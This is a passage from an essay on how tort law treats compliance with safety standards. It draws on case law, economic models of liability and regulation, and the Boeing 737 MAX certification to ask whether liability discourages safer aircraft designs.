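Breaking a rule does not always prove fault, either. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), the same court refused to treat a practitioner as negligent merely because he had no medical licence, since that did not show that his treatment was careless. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), it excused pedestrians who had broken a traffic rule because obeying it would have put them in greater danger. An engineer who leaves out a required feature because it makes the product less safe is in a similar position to those pedestrians.

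An aircraft company that departs from a rule with the FAA's permission has not violated it. A design with an equivalent level of safety finding complies with the law by a recognised route. A plaintiff can still argue that the ordinary rule would have produced a safer aircraft, but should not be able to win just by showing that the design departs from it.

### A survey of 107 cases

To see how courts apply these principles to technology, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database. They looked for opinions in which phrases such as "industry standard" appeared near words such as "liability", along with opinions on design defects that mentioned standards bodies such as ASTM. They read the results and kept 107 cases with a substantial discussion of how a standard bore on the decision.

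Hurwitz and Lu's main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that failure to comply is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), for example, a federal court in Georgia let jurors consider international standards as one factor, but would not instruct them that a violation automatically proved a breach of duty. They expect courts to treat AI standards similarly.

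Many of the disputes were about what the jury should be allowed to hear. Several judges refused to let plaintiffs use workplace safety rules against a manufacturer, because those rules apply to employers. Judges also considered when a standard was published. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's supreme court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court allowed the plaintiffs to use a later standard as evidence that a more stable design had been feasible. This partly supports Cosgrove's complaint that courts judge old designs by newer rules.

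The sample cannot show how often compliance protects a defendant. It contains only reported decisions, so it leaves out claims that settled early and claims that nobody brought. If lawyers avoid suing firms that complied, the sample misses the strongest effect of compliance. The cases also come from states with different rules, and Hurwitz and Lu warn that the cases are better suited to identifying recurring questions than to drawing firm conclusions. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that tort law "consistently resists" treating standards as decisive.

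A language model also did part of the analysis. Hurwitz and a research assistant summarised the cases, and Hurwitz outlined the findings. He then gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, asked it to look for further patterns and had it write a first draft of the survey, which he revised. To check the results, he asked the model whether it was making anything up, then told it that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example. These checks are weak, because a model that has invented a case may also say that the case is real. The published footnotes still give inconsistent volume and page numbers for one of the main cases, *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, although people make that kind of mistake too.

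The central finding is probably safe, because the Restatements and the leading cases agree with it. The finer patterns need more caution.

### The Sikkelee case

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gives aircraft manufacturers little help in court. It directs the FAA to set "minimum standards" for aircraft design, and its savings clause makes the Act's remedies additional to any others the law provides. No clause expressly displaces state claims over defective designs.

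The industry's best argument came from *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), a case about operating an aircraft rather than designing one. Passengers injured in turbulence sued because the crew had switched on the seatbelt sign but had not warned them aloud. The Third Circuit held that federal law alone sets the standard of care in "aviation safety", although state law still provides the damages. Manufacturers argued that aviation safety must include aircraft design.

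*Sikkelee* tested that argument. In July 2005 David Sikkelee died when the Cessna 172 he was flying crashed shortly after takeoff in North Carolina. His widow, Jill, sued the engine's maker, Lycoming, a division of Avco. She argued that vibration had loosened the screws holding together the carburettor, which mixes fuel and air, and that leaking fuel had caused the engine to lose power. In 2014 a trial judge rejected her design claims, holding that Lycoming had met the standard of care as a matter of law because the FAA had certified the engine. If that ruling had survived, a type certificate would have been close to a complete safe harbour.

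#### Certification as a minimum

The Third Circuit overturned it in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2016), explaining that *Abdullah* covered what happens in the air. Federal rules forbid operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly, and a jury can apply that as a general standard of care. The design rules contain nothing similar. They set technical conditions for obtaining a certificate, such as a minimum number of igniters in an electric ignition system, and the trial judge had found it impractical to turn them into jury instructions.

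The court also noted that state law had governed claims over defective aircraft since before the present system of certificates existed, and that Congress had never clearly said it wanted to change this. A 1994 law that bars most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old would have been pointless if federal law already blocked such claims, and no federal appeals court had held that it did. Manufacturers warned that juries in different states would apply unpredictable standards, but the court answered that it was only preserving the arrangement under which the industry had always worked.

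The FAA had proposed a compromise in which juries would apply a federal standard of care, and a certificate would block a claim only if the plaintiff was attacking a feature that the agency had expressly approved, not one it had left to the manufacturer. The court rejected the federal standard of care but agreed that a certificate could sometimes create a conflict with state law. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether this one did.

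#### Whether Lycoming could have changed the design

Lycoming now argued, more narrowly, that it could not have obeyed both the FAA and a state law that demanded a different carburettor. A manufacturer generally has to build its product as the certificate describes and needs the FAA's approval for major changes. The trial judge agreed, but the Third Circuit reversed him again, by two votes to one, according to the law firm Jones Day (2018). Judge Shwartz (2018) wrote the majority opinion, which Avco's *Appendix* (2019) to its petition for Supreme Court review reprints in full.

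The majority compared Lycoming with two kinds of drug company. The maker of a generic drug has to copy the brand-name label, so the Supreme Court has held that a state cannot make it liable for failing to change the label. The maker of a brand-name drug can strengthen a warning first and get the FDA's approval later. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a claim against a brand-name maker proceed because the company could have strengthened its warning this way and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change.

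The majority thought Lycoming was more like the brand-name company. It had changed its certified engine many times, and the FAA had approved the changes quickly. By 1972 the FAA had sent Lycoming 45 reports of the problem and asked what it proposed to do. Lycoming responded the next year with a bulletin that told mechanics to check the screws and, if necessary, tighten them, but it kept the design. Since there was no evidence that the FAA would have refused a better fastening, the majority held that a jury should decide the case. It added that manufacturers would have little incentive to fix known problems if a certificate protected them from lawsuits.

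The dissenting judge objected that a company that has to ask permission cannot make the change on its own. The objection has some force, because the same court had written in 2016 that the mere possibility of FAA approval does not make it possible to comply with both federal and state law. The majority also conceded that the FAA has no explicit equivalent of the procedure that lets a brand-name drug company act first. Jones Day noted that the ruling left open the argument that a state claim might obstruct the purposes of federal law even if the manufacturer could comply with both federal and state law.

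The decision therefore leaves preemption possible for some certified designs. A manufacturer would have a stronger defence if it had asked the FAA to approve a change and the FAA had refused.

### Where federal approval does block claims

Manufacturers of military aircraft have much more protection. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The government is the customer for military equipment and has made a decision about the design, whereas the FAA only checks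 a design that a private company wants to sell.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag. Regulators had deliberately let car makers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the claim would have taken that choice away. But in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a claim over a seatbelt, because it did not think that preserving the manufacturer's choice was an important aim of the seatbelt rule. The protection in *Geier* covers any of the permitted options, including one that few competitors use, so it does not favour the conventional design.

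The law on medical devices comes closer to reversing premise 1. Congress barred states from setting device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, but whether this blocks a patient's claims depends on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let claims proceed over a pacemaker component that the FDA had cleared because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. In *Riegel*, the FDA had fully reviewed a heart catheter for safety and effectiveness, and the Court held that this barred claims that the catheter should have had a safer design.

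A full review took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average, compared with about 20 for a clearance. A high-risk device with no equivalent on the market needs the full review, so a company with a new device can end up with better legal protection than a company with a near copy. But the company with the new device has to prove far more before selling it, as we would expect from premise 2.

Lycoming's side relied on *Riegel*, and the Third Circuit agreed that the FAA's process was similar in rigor to the medical device approval process in that case. An application for a wide-body airliner might include 300,000 drawings and 1,600 hours of flight tests. But *Riegel* depended on a preemption clause that Congress wrote for medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Act has no such clause for aircraft design.

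#### Monsanto v. Durnell

In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court applied the reasoning of *Riegel* to pesticide labels. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning. Monsanto had to use that label until the EPA approved or required a different one.

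On 25 June 2026 the Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Court held that Durnell's claim would impose such a requirement. He had argued that state and federal law required the same thing, an adequate warning. The Court found this too general, because the EPA decides which specific warnings are adequate. Justice Jackson argued in her dissent that the majority had put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection, News From The States reported.

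The decision left *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) in place. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, explains that the Court distinguished claims that a pesticide works badly from claims that it is unsafe, because the EPA reviews safety when it registers the product. Dechert (2026), another firm, reads the opinion as a sign that the same analysis applies to other products whose statutes have similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

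*Durnell* probably changes little for aircraft, because the Court was interpreting words that the Federal Aviation Act lacks. The facts also differed, since the EPA had looked at the alleged danger and concluded that no warning was needed, whereas the FAA had told Lycoming about the loose screws and asked the company for proposals.

Even for pesticides, preemption does not quite support premise 1. If a manufacturer persuades the EPA to accept a stronger warning, federal law will protect the new label just as it protected the old one. The manufacturer faces no penalty for the improvement, but it also gains nothing in court, because it was already safe from such claims. A critic could reasonably worry that the law does not reward improvements, but that is a different problem from punishing departures.

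### Advantages that the formal rules leave out

A company deciding what to build cares more about what it will have to pay than about legal doctrine. Complying with a safety standard may save it money even in a state where courts treat compliance only as evidence.

The best evidence concerns punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. A company that followed the accepted standard can argue that it did not knowingly disregard a danger. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a federal court threw out a claim for punitive damages before trial because the forklift complied with industry and workplace standards. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally reject punitive damages when the defendant complied. A manufacturer that fears one enormous award more than many ordinary ones might value this protection highly.

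Compliance may also persuade juries. Courts sometimes exclude a standard from evidence because they worry jurors will treat it as conclusive. Robb wrote his article to help plaintiffs' lawyers overcome the argument that compliance equals safety, which suggests that they find it effective. Both are evidence of what judges and lawyers expect, not of how juries vote.

If compliance affects verdicts, it should affect settlements too. Suppose a manufacturer faces a $10 million claim and has a 50% chance of losing. If evidence of compliance reduces that chance to 40%, the expected award falls from $5 million to $4 million, and the plaintiff may settle for less. Insurers could pass some of the saving on through lower premiums. But most settlements are confidential, and reported cases contain almost no information about premiums, so these effects are plausible but largely untested.

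Whatever these advantages are worth, they did not keep legal costs low for the engine company that Peterman described.

### Whether departing makes things worse

A prescriptive FAA standard at first required safety wire to keep the bolts on Lycoming's carburettor from loosening. Lycoming asked to use hex-head screws with lock tabs instead, and the FAA agreed. After the crash, Jill Sikkelee argued that safety wire would have been the better design.

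The old requirement gave her a feasible alternative to compare with Lycoming's design. It also undermined the company's preemption defence, because the FAA was unlikely to refuse a design it had once required. If Lycoming had kept the wire, she would have needed to find another alternative and show that the FAA would have accepted it, which is the disadvantage that critics of safety standards describe.

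But the case is a poor example of a safer design losing out. The screws in Lycoming's version came loose on some aircraft, and the company had known this for decades before the crash. The Third Circuit left it to a jury to decide whether the wire would have worked better and whether loose screws caused the accident. If the new fastening had been more reliable, there would have been fewer reports of trouble and a weaker case against the company.

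A standard also helps plaintiffs by giving their expert witnesses something to measure the product against. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a California court rejected a claim partly because the expert offered only a personal opinion that the standards should have been higher. An expert who criticises a nonstandard design can cite the published standard instead.

However, a company that departs from a standard with the FAA's approval may have better evidence than one that complies. Cirrus, for example, could show a jury the FAA's accident review and its reasons for accepting the parachute. A competitor with a conventional wing might have little more than a test result and a certificate. Under the compromise the FAA proposed in *Sikkelee*, a preemption defence would also be stronger for a feature the agency had expressly approved than for one it had left to the manufacturer. The 2018 decision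 makes that defence less useful to Cirrus, which would struggle to prove that the FAA would have refused a conventional wing.

The safer a new design is, the less a disadvantage in court matters. If the design prevents one accident in ten, the company is worse off once each remaining accident costs about 11% more than it would have under the standard, so a modest legal penalty could cancel the savings from a small improvement. If the design halves the number of accidents, the cost of each would have to double to cancel the savings, and nothing in these cases suggests a penalty that large.

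Civil aviation therefore fits premise 1 only loosely. Certification gives a manufacturer no general safe harbour, so one that keeps the standard design may still have to pay if it fails. The standard design is probably somewhat easier to defend, mainly because the plaintiff has to find another benchmark and is less likely to win punitive damages. That could discourage a company from making a small change whose benefits are hard to prove, but it is a weak reason to reject a design that would clearly prevent many accidents.

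## The economic case for and against protecting compliance

Premise 3 holds that legal protection for the standard design, together with the cost of proving an alternative, leads firms to keep designs they would otherwise replace. A manufacturer may still build an unusual design if it expects that design to be only slightly harder to defend in court. Economists and legal scholars have modelled this choice, and they disagree about whether the law should protect firms that comply. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what firms, regulators and courts know.

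### Why combine regulation with lawsuits

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between regulation and lawsuits as ways to control a risk: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), models the first three mathematically and omits running costs.

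In the model, a firm spends x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best if the firm chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that faces only lawsuits minimises its own costs instead:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

A firm spends too little on care if the probability q that victims sue is less than 1, perhaps because nobody can trace a cancer to a particular workplace. It also spends too little if its total assets, y, are worth less than the harm it could do, as a dam owner's might be.

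A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring care directly. But the regulator in the model does not know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard that suits the average firm. Relatively harmless firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little.

Combining regulation with liability is usually best, because the standard sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident costs between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the firm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. If victims sue 90% of the time and each firm has $80,000 in assets, the regulator can lower the standard to $70, because all but the least dangerous firms choose to spend more. If victims sue only half the time and each firm has $60,000, the threat of lawsuits no longer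 leads any firm to spend more than the standard requires, so the best standard is again $86.12.

One argument against a complete safe harbour is that if a firm's liability ended once it met the standard, it would have no legal reason to do more, and the regulator would again be relying on the standard alone. Shavell noted that the law generally gives no such immunity, which is roughly in line with the model.

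The model fits aircraft imperfectly. The FAA examines each design, so it knows more about individual manufacturers than the model's regulator does, although the manufacturers supply the data. A bigger problem is that the model treats care as a single quantity, so a firm can always exceed the standard and still comply. Cirrus wanted to replace what the spin rule required with something else, and the model does not cover that choice.

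### Custom as a tax on new designs

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that courts judge firms by custom, meaning the precautions and technologies already in common use, and that this penalises innovators and favours firms that copy existing technology. A company that ignores its industry's safety customs has to overcome a presumption that it was negligent. If its product departs from the customary design, it is more likely to lose a defect case. Courts also expect doctors to provide customary care.

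Parchomovsky and Stein add that rules of evidence can make this worse. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* lets a jury infer negligence from an unusual accident involving something that only the defendant controlled. A defendant who took conventional precautions can argue that the accident was not unusual in the sense the doctrine requires, but one who took a new kind of precaution may not be able to. In states that follow the *Frye* rule, courts exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, so an innovator may struggle to present evidence for a new method to the jury.

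Their main example is an imaginary doctor, Jane, who invents a way to stabilise the heads of people who hurt their backs in car accidents. Her method permanently injures 2% of patients, while the customary one injures 5% and costs the same. They suggest that doctors who use the customary method might win every lawsuit, while those who use Jane's might have to compensate every patient it injures. In that case, a hospital that treated 1,000 patients would pay for none of the 50 injuries caused by the customary method, but for all 20 caused by Jane's. If Jane expected this, she might not develop a new method at all.

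These are extreme assumptions. A doctor who switches is worse off only if injuries under the new method cost, on average, more than two and a half times as much as injuries under the old one. A gap that large is plausible in medicine, where custom largely defines what the law expects, but less plausible for aircraft, because courts rarely treat compliance as conclusive.

Parchomovsky and Stein accept that many innovations survive, especially those that greatly improve on existing technology. They worry more about ideas that need expensive research, and about inventions that companies develop and sometimes patent but never sell. They also expect companies to focus on small refinements of familiar technology, because these stay close to custom.

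In *Tort vs. Technology*, Henderson is much less worried about American law. He argues that outside product cases, courts do not impose strict liability on new technology or use later knowledge to judge whether a firm was careful. In product cases, they refuse to declare a whole category of product defective, so a plaintiff cannot win just by arguing, for example, that trampolines should not be sold. Henderson admits that his assessment is not empirically rigorous. The rule about categories also helps the inventor of a new kind of product more than an aircraft maker with an unusual wing, because a plaintiff can still compare that wing with other manufacturers' wings.

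Parchomovsky and Stein propose two possible reforms. "Equalizing down" would end the special status of custom, leaving courts to weigh the costs and benefits of each design. "Equalizing up" would keep that status and extend it to innovations. They concede that custom makes verdicts more predictable and protects defendants from jurors' whims, but argue that these benefits are limited, whereas a single medical innovation could save thousands of lives. A bad innovation could also kill many people, so the argument depends on someone being able to tell good innovations from bad ones.

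Either reform would treat the two designs more equally, but that may not be enough to get the safer one built. Jane's case doesn't show this problem because her method costs no more than the old one.

### An invented example with two designs

Suppose a manufacturer can choose between a standard design that would cause $50 million of harm over its lifetime and an alternative that would cause $30 million of harm but cost $5 million more to build. These figures are invented. Society would be better off with the alternative, because its harm and extra building cost total $35 million, which is less than the $50 million of harm from the standard design.

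The manufacturer looks only at the costs it has to pay itself:

| Share of the harm the firm pays | Firm's cost with the standard design | Firm's cost with the alternative | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% under either design | $50m | $35m | Switches |
| 20% under the standard, 80% under the alternative | $10m | $29m | Keeps the standard |
| 20% under either design | $10m | $11m | Keeps the standard |
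| 50% under either design | $25m | $20m | Switches |
| 50% under either design, with $6m to prove the alternative | $25m | $26m | Keeps the standard |

Critics of safety standards usually have in mind something like the 20% and 80% case, where the firm pays 20% of the harm under the standard design and 80% under the alternative. Removing the standard design's protection works better than extending it to the alternative. If the firm had to pay 80% under either design, the standard design would cost it $40 million and the alternative $29 million, including the extra $5 million spent on safety, so it would switch. If it paid 20% under either design, it would keep the standard one, because spending $5 million on the alternative would prevent $20 million of harm but save the firm only $4 million.

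A general rule follows. Let s be the share of the harm that the firm pays under either design, and let K be the cost, in millions of dollars, of proving the alternative. The standard design costs the firm 50s and the alternative costs it 30s + 5 + K. The firm therefore switches only if

20s > 5 + K

If proof costs nothing, the company will switch to the better design only if it has to pay for more than 25% of the harm. If proof costs $6 million, that threshold rises to 55%. If the company pays for all the harm, it will switch whenever proof costs less than $15 million, which is also when switching benefits society.

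Unequal protection, low liability or the cost of proof can alone keep the firm from switching designs. If the firm pays 50% under the standard design and 80% under the alternative, staying costs it $25 million and switching costs $29 million, so it stays even if proof is free. If it pays 20% under either design, it stays because it has too little to gain from switching. If it pays 50% under either design, it stays if proof costs $6 million. A legislature that extends a safe harbour to alternative designs removes only the unequal protection, and it may reduce liability so much that the firm no longer has a reason to switch.

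The unequal treatment also has to be fairly large to deter a firm from switching designs. If proof is free, a firm that pays for 50% of the harm under the standard design will still switch as long as it would pay for less than two-thirds of the harm under the alternative. In civil aviation, the legal difference between standard and unusual designs seems modest, and makers of small aircraft have faced so much litigation that low liability is probably not what holds them back. The cost of proof is the most likely obstacle for them.

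### Why mistaken courts may justify protection

The manufacturer in this example always sells one of the two designs, but heavy liability might lead it to sell nothing. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) modelled that possibility in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* and found that a safe harbour can sometimes increase useful activity.

They assume that the activity is worth more to society than to the firm, and that the government cannot make up the difference with a subsidy. A drug company, for example, may earn much less than its drug is worth to patients. Cirrus was in a similar position because competitors could use the policy it had persuaded the FAA to adopt.

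In the model, some firms have safe designs that would not benefit from an extra precaution, while others have unsafe designs and should take it. After an accident, a court can see whether the firm took the precaution but may misjudge whether the design needed it.

In a hypothetical example, the precaution costs $8 million. Without it, an unsafe design has a 10% chance of an accident, and the court recognises an unsafe design 80% of the time. The court must therefore set damages of at least $100 million to make the precaution worthwhile, because expected damages are then 10% × 80% × $100 million, or $8 million.

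Firms with safe designs risk paying the same damages. Suppose a safe design has a 5% chance of an accident, and the court wrongly judges it unsafe 20% of the time. The firm expects to pay 5% × 20% × $100 million, or $1 million, although it should pay nothing. If it would earn less than that, it stays out of the market, and society loses a useful product. Lawsuits alone would be enough if courts rarely made this mistake, or if firms captured nearly all the value of what they sold.

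A regulator can help by examining designs in advance. If it classifies a design as safe, the court awards lower damages or none. This works only if the regulator is good enough at telling safe designs from unsafe ones. Schwartzstein and Shleifer found that regulation alone is no better than litigation alone if the regulator makes the same mistakes as the courts.

If the regulator never mistakes an unsafe design for a safe one, the firms it approves should have full protection. If it sometimes does, full protection is best only when

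b ≥ πh

where b is the value of the activity to society, π is the chance of an accident with an unsafe design and no precaution, and h is the harm from an accident. The activity has to be worth having even from a careless firm with an unsafe design. If an accident in the invented example causes $200 million of harm, the expected harm from such a firm is $20 million. A product worth at least that much to society should get full protection.

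For a less valuable product, courts should reduce damages only enough to keep safe firms in the market. If the least profitable safe firm would earn $500,000 before liability, damages against approved firms should fall from $100 million to $50 million, because the firm's expected liability would then be 5% × 20% × $50 million, or $500,000. Damages of $50 million are too low to make careless firms with unsafe designs take the precaution, but they keep some of those firms out of the market.

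Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that full protection "should be quite rare". They think vaccines and treatments for terminally ill people might qualify, but they find no justification for full protection in airplane safety maintenance. Even their argument for safe harbours therefore supports only partial protection for aircraft makers.

Protection in the model also depends on whether the regulator judges a design safe, however unusual the design is. Once the FAA had accepted the SR20, Cirrus would have qualified on the same terms as its competitors. A safe harbour that covered only designs matching a prescriptive standard would help firms that copy those designs and leave innovators exposed to the courts' mistakes.

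The share of harm a firm pays for can affect both whether it sells anything and which design it chooses. Suppose the manufacturer with two designs in the earlier example would earn $30 million before paying for any harm or for the alternative's extra costs, and the product is worth $60 million to society. If the firm pays for all the harm, even the alternative costs it $35 million in harm and extra costs, so it sells nothing. If it pays for 20% of the harm, it sells the standard design. If it pays for 50%, it sells the alternative and makes $10 million, which is the best result for society.

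If proof is free, the firm sells the safer design at any liability share between 25% and about 83%. If proof costs $6 million, the share must be between 55% and about 63%. Above $7 million, no share works, because any liability high enough to make the firm prefer the safer design also drives the firm out of the market. Switching would still benefit society at any proof cost below $15 million, so when proof is expensive, making it cheaper may achieve more than changing the level of liability.

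### Judging care by results

Courts could instead change what they count as reasonable care. *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2014) studies cases in which a court cannot verify what it cost a firm or a victim to adopt a new technology. Negligence rulings alone then cannot ensure the right adoption decisions, and people may adopt the technology too often or too rarely. The court can still improve the outcome by requiring more or less care than would otherwise be ideal, depending on whether the technology reduces or increases expected harm.

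In an earlier version of the paper, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013) argued that the negligence standard should depend mainly on the safety someone achieves and less on what they spend on precautions. Whoever pays for an innovation can then keep the benefit.

As another invented example, suppose a manufacturer needs $10 million of inspections to make a conventional aircraft acceptably safe. With a new $4 million sensor, it could reach the same level of safety with only $3 million of inspections. If a court judges the firm's care by its spending on inspections, the firm still has to spend $10 million on them, and the sensor is an extra expense. If the court judges care by the level of safety achieved, the firm can buy the sensor and spend $7 million in total, saving $3 million.

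This is much like applying a performance-based standard in court, and it has a similar weakness. A court usually sees one crash, which is poor evidence of how often a design fails. The firm would have to show its accident rate through tests and records, and collecting them is part of what makes departing from a standard expensive.

A firm also gains nothing by being safer than the court requires. Suppose the court in the two-design example accepts any design that causes no more than $50 million of harm. Both designs pass, so the firm pays no damages for either and keeps the standard one to save $5 million. The court could demand a safer design, but only if it knew one was feasible.

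Under strict liability, the court does not need to know this, because the firm pays for whatever harm occurs. The 2013 paper therefore recommends strict liability if the person causing the harm can adopt a technology that reduces it, and negligence if the victim can. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) similarly finds that, in its model, makers of autonomous cars invest more efficiently in research under strict liability than under negligence.

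But strict liability never does better than negligence in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, and it tends to keep more firms out of the market because even careful firms have to pay damages. The disagreement is largely about how much of a product's value its maker captures. When the maker captures all of it, strict liability gives the ideal result in their model too.

### When the maker is wrong about its design

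The manufacturer in the two-design example knows how much harm each design will cause, but real innovators can be wrong. Suppose the alternative would cause $80 million of harm, but the firm believes it would cause $30 million. If the firm pays half the harm, it expects to bear costs of $25 million if it stays with its design and $20 million if it switches, so it switches. If it pays for all the harm, it expects $50 million and $35 million, and still switches. Higher liability does not correct the mistake, because the firm does not expect to pay for the extra harm. It would learn the truth, and have good reason to switch back, only after enough accidents had hurt people.

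A test can reveal the problem earlier. Suppose the alternative has a one in four chance of being this dangerous, and a $6 million test would always detect the danger. If the firm switches without testing, the expected total cost to society is $47.5 million, a little below the $50 million cost of the standard design. If it tests first and switches only when the alternative passes, the expected cost is $44.75 million including the test, so the test is worth paying for.

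If the alternative design has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, the test is not worth paying for. Switching without a test would cost society $40 million on average, while testing first would cost $42.5 million. In this example, the test is the best choice only if the chance of a dangerous design is between about 17% and 60%. Society should accept the alternative without a test if the chance is lower, and keep the standard design without paying for a test if it is higher.

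A firm that is confident in its design sees no point in the test, so a regulator has to require it. This is probably the best economic defence of the burden in premise 2. But requiring the test can also leave society worse off. The firm that pays half the harm, and believes its new design is good, expects to pay $25 million if it keeps the standard design and $26 million if it buys the test and switches. It therefore keeps the standard design, which costs society $50 million, more than if the firm had switched without testing.

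If someone else paid $2 million towards the test, the firm would compare $25 million with $24 million and go ahead. Society's expected cost would then fall to $44.75 million, including the full price of the test. Competitors who expect to use the same idea might have reason to contribute, but each would prefer that others pay.

Shavell considered a related case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. In his example with firms worth $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is $70 if firms estimate the risk correctly. It rises to $81 if an accident would do $10,000 more harm than they expect. If an accident would do $10,000 less harm, no standard is necessary, because the fear of lawsuits already makes firms careful enough. With a truly new design, however, the regulator may know no more than the firm and may have to ask for tests before setting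 a sensible standard.

### When the firm cannot pay

Suppose now that the harm comes from one accident costing $500 million. The chance of that accident is 10% with the standard design and 6% with the alternative, so the expected harm is still $50 million and $30 million. The manufacturer is liable for all of the harm but has only $100 million.

The firm expects to pay $10 million in damages with the standard design and $6 million with the alternative, which also costs $5 million more to build. The alternative would therefore cost it $11 million in total, so it keeps the standard design, just as it would if a safe harbour had relieved it of 80% of its liability. Abolishing every safe harbour would not change its decision. The alternative would become worthwhile only if the firm had more than $125 million at stake.

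The firm has even less reason to choose a design that makes accidents less severe. If the alternative left the chance of an accident at 10% but reduced the harm from $500 million to $300 million, the firm would still lose its $100 million in an accident with either design, so spending another $5 million on the safer one would save it nothing.

Regulation may be the better tool for such firms. In Shavell's model, regulation alone is best when firms have few enough assets, because lawsuits no longer lead anyone to exceed the standard. A regulator that knew about the alternative design and had reason to trust it could require it. Compulsory insurance might also help, but only if the insurer could tell which design was safer and charged less for it.

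Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that regulators often deal with large corporations that have plenty of money and insurance, so an inability to pay cannot explain all regulation. But even a large firm may be unable to pay for a large enough disaster. An ordinary crash can be more than a small start-up can pay for. The start-up may then have little reason to worry about the size of a court award, and much more reason to worry about the cost of proof, which it has to pay before it can sell anything.

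## The Boeing 737 and unleaded aviation fuel

Proving that a new design is safe is expensive, which makes an already approved design attractive. The FAA's rules for modified aircraft make it more so by letting a company keep parts of an old design without testing them against newer standards. Boeing used those rules for the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. By contrast, a small Oklahoma company won FAA approval for a new unleaded aviation fuel, but hardly any airports sell it, partly because it lacks an industry standard that the FAA did not require.

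Both cases test premise 3, that firms keep standard designs they would otherwise replace, and premise 4, that the safer designs lost this way outweigh the unsafe ones that the standards screen out.

### The changed product rule

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. It approved the MAX 50 years later by amending the same certificate.

Under 14 CFR 21.101, known as the changed product rule, a modified aircraft normally has to meet the safety rules in force when the company applies for the change. The company can use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. Even after a significant change, older rules can apply to any part of the aircraft that the change does not affect, and to an affected part if meeting the newest rule would be impractical or would add little to safety. A company needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would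 have to investigate the whole design again.

These exceptions are sensible, because a manufacturer might keep an old engine if fitting a better one meant redesigning the doors and seats to current standards. But the exceptions also make an old design cheaper than a new one, which has to meet every current rule.

Official reviews disagreed about how much this mattered for the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, recommended in 2019 that regulators assess each change for its effect on the whole aircraft. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in 2020 that treating the MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. That committee was considering how thoroughly the FAA examines a design, but the rule can also influence which design a company submits.

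### Pilot training and crew alerts

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In both crashes, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator training. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed calling MCAS an extension of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.

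The committee also described a Boeing engineer's complaint that managers had rejected a system for checking airspeed readings against other data, objecting to its cost and its possible effect on pilot training. The newer 787 already had such a system. If that account is right, Boeing knew of a feature that might improve safety and left it out, partly to keep the new aircraft similar to the old one, which is close to what premise 3 predicts.

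Boeing also kept the 737's older way of alerting the crew to faults. Boeing's other airliners had a central display that sorted messages by urgency to help pilots decide what to do first. The FAA tightened its rule on crew alerts before Boeing applied to certify the MAX, but Boeing obtained an exception from parts of it by arguing that full compliance would be impractical.

The exception may have mattered in the accidents. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command without simulating the other alerts that a faulty sensor would cause. The crews faced several of these alerts at once. But MCAS itself was new, and nobody can say whether a better alerting system would have helped the pilots enough to recover.

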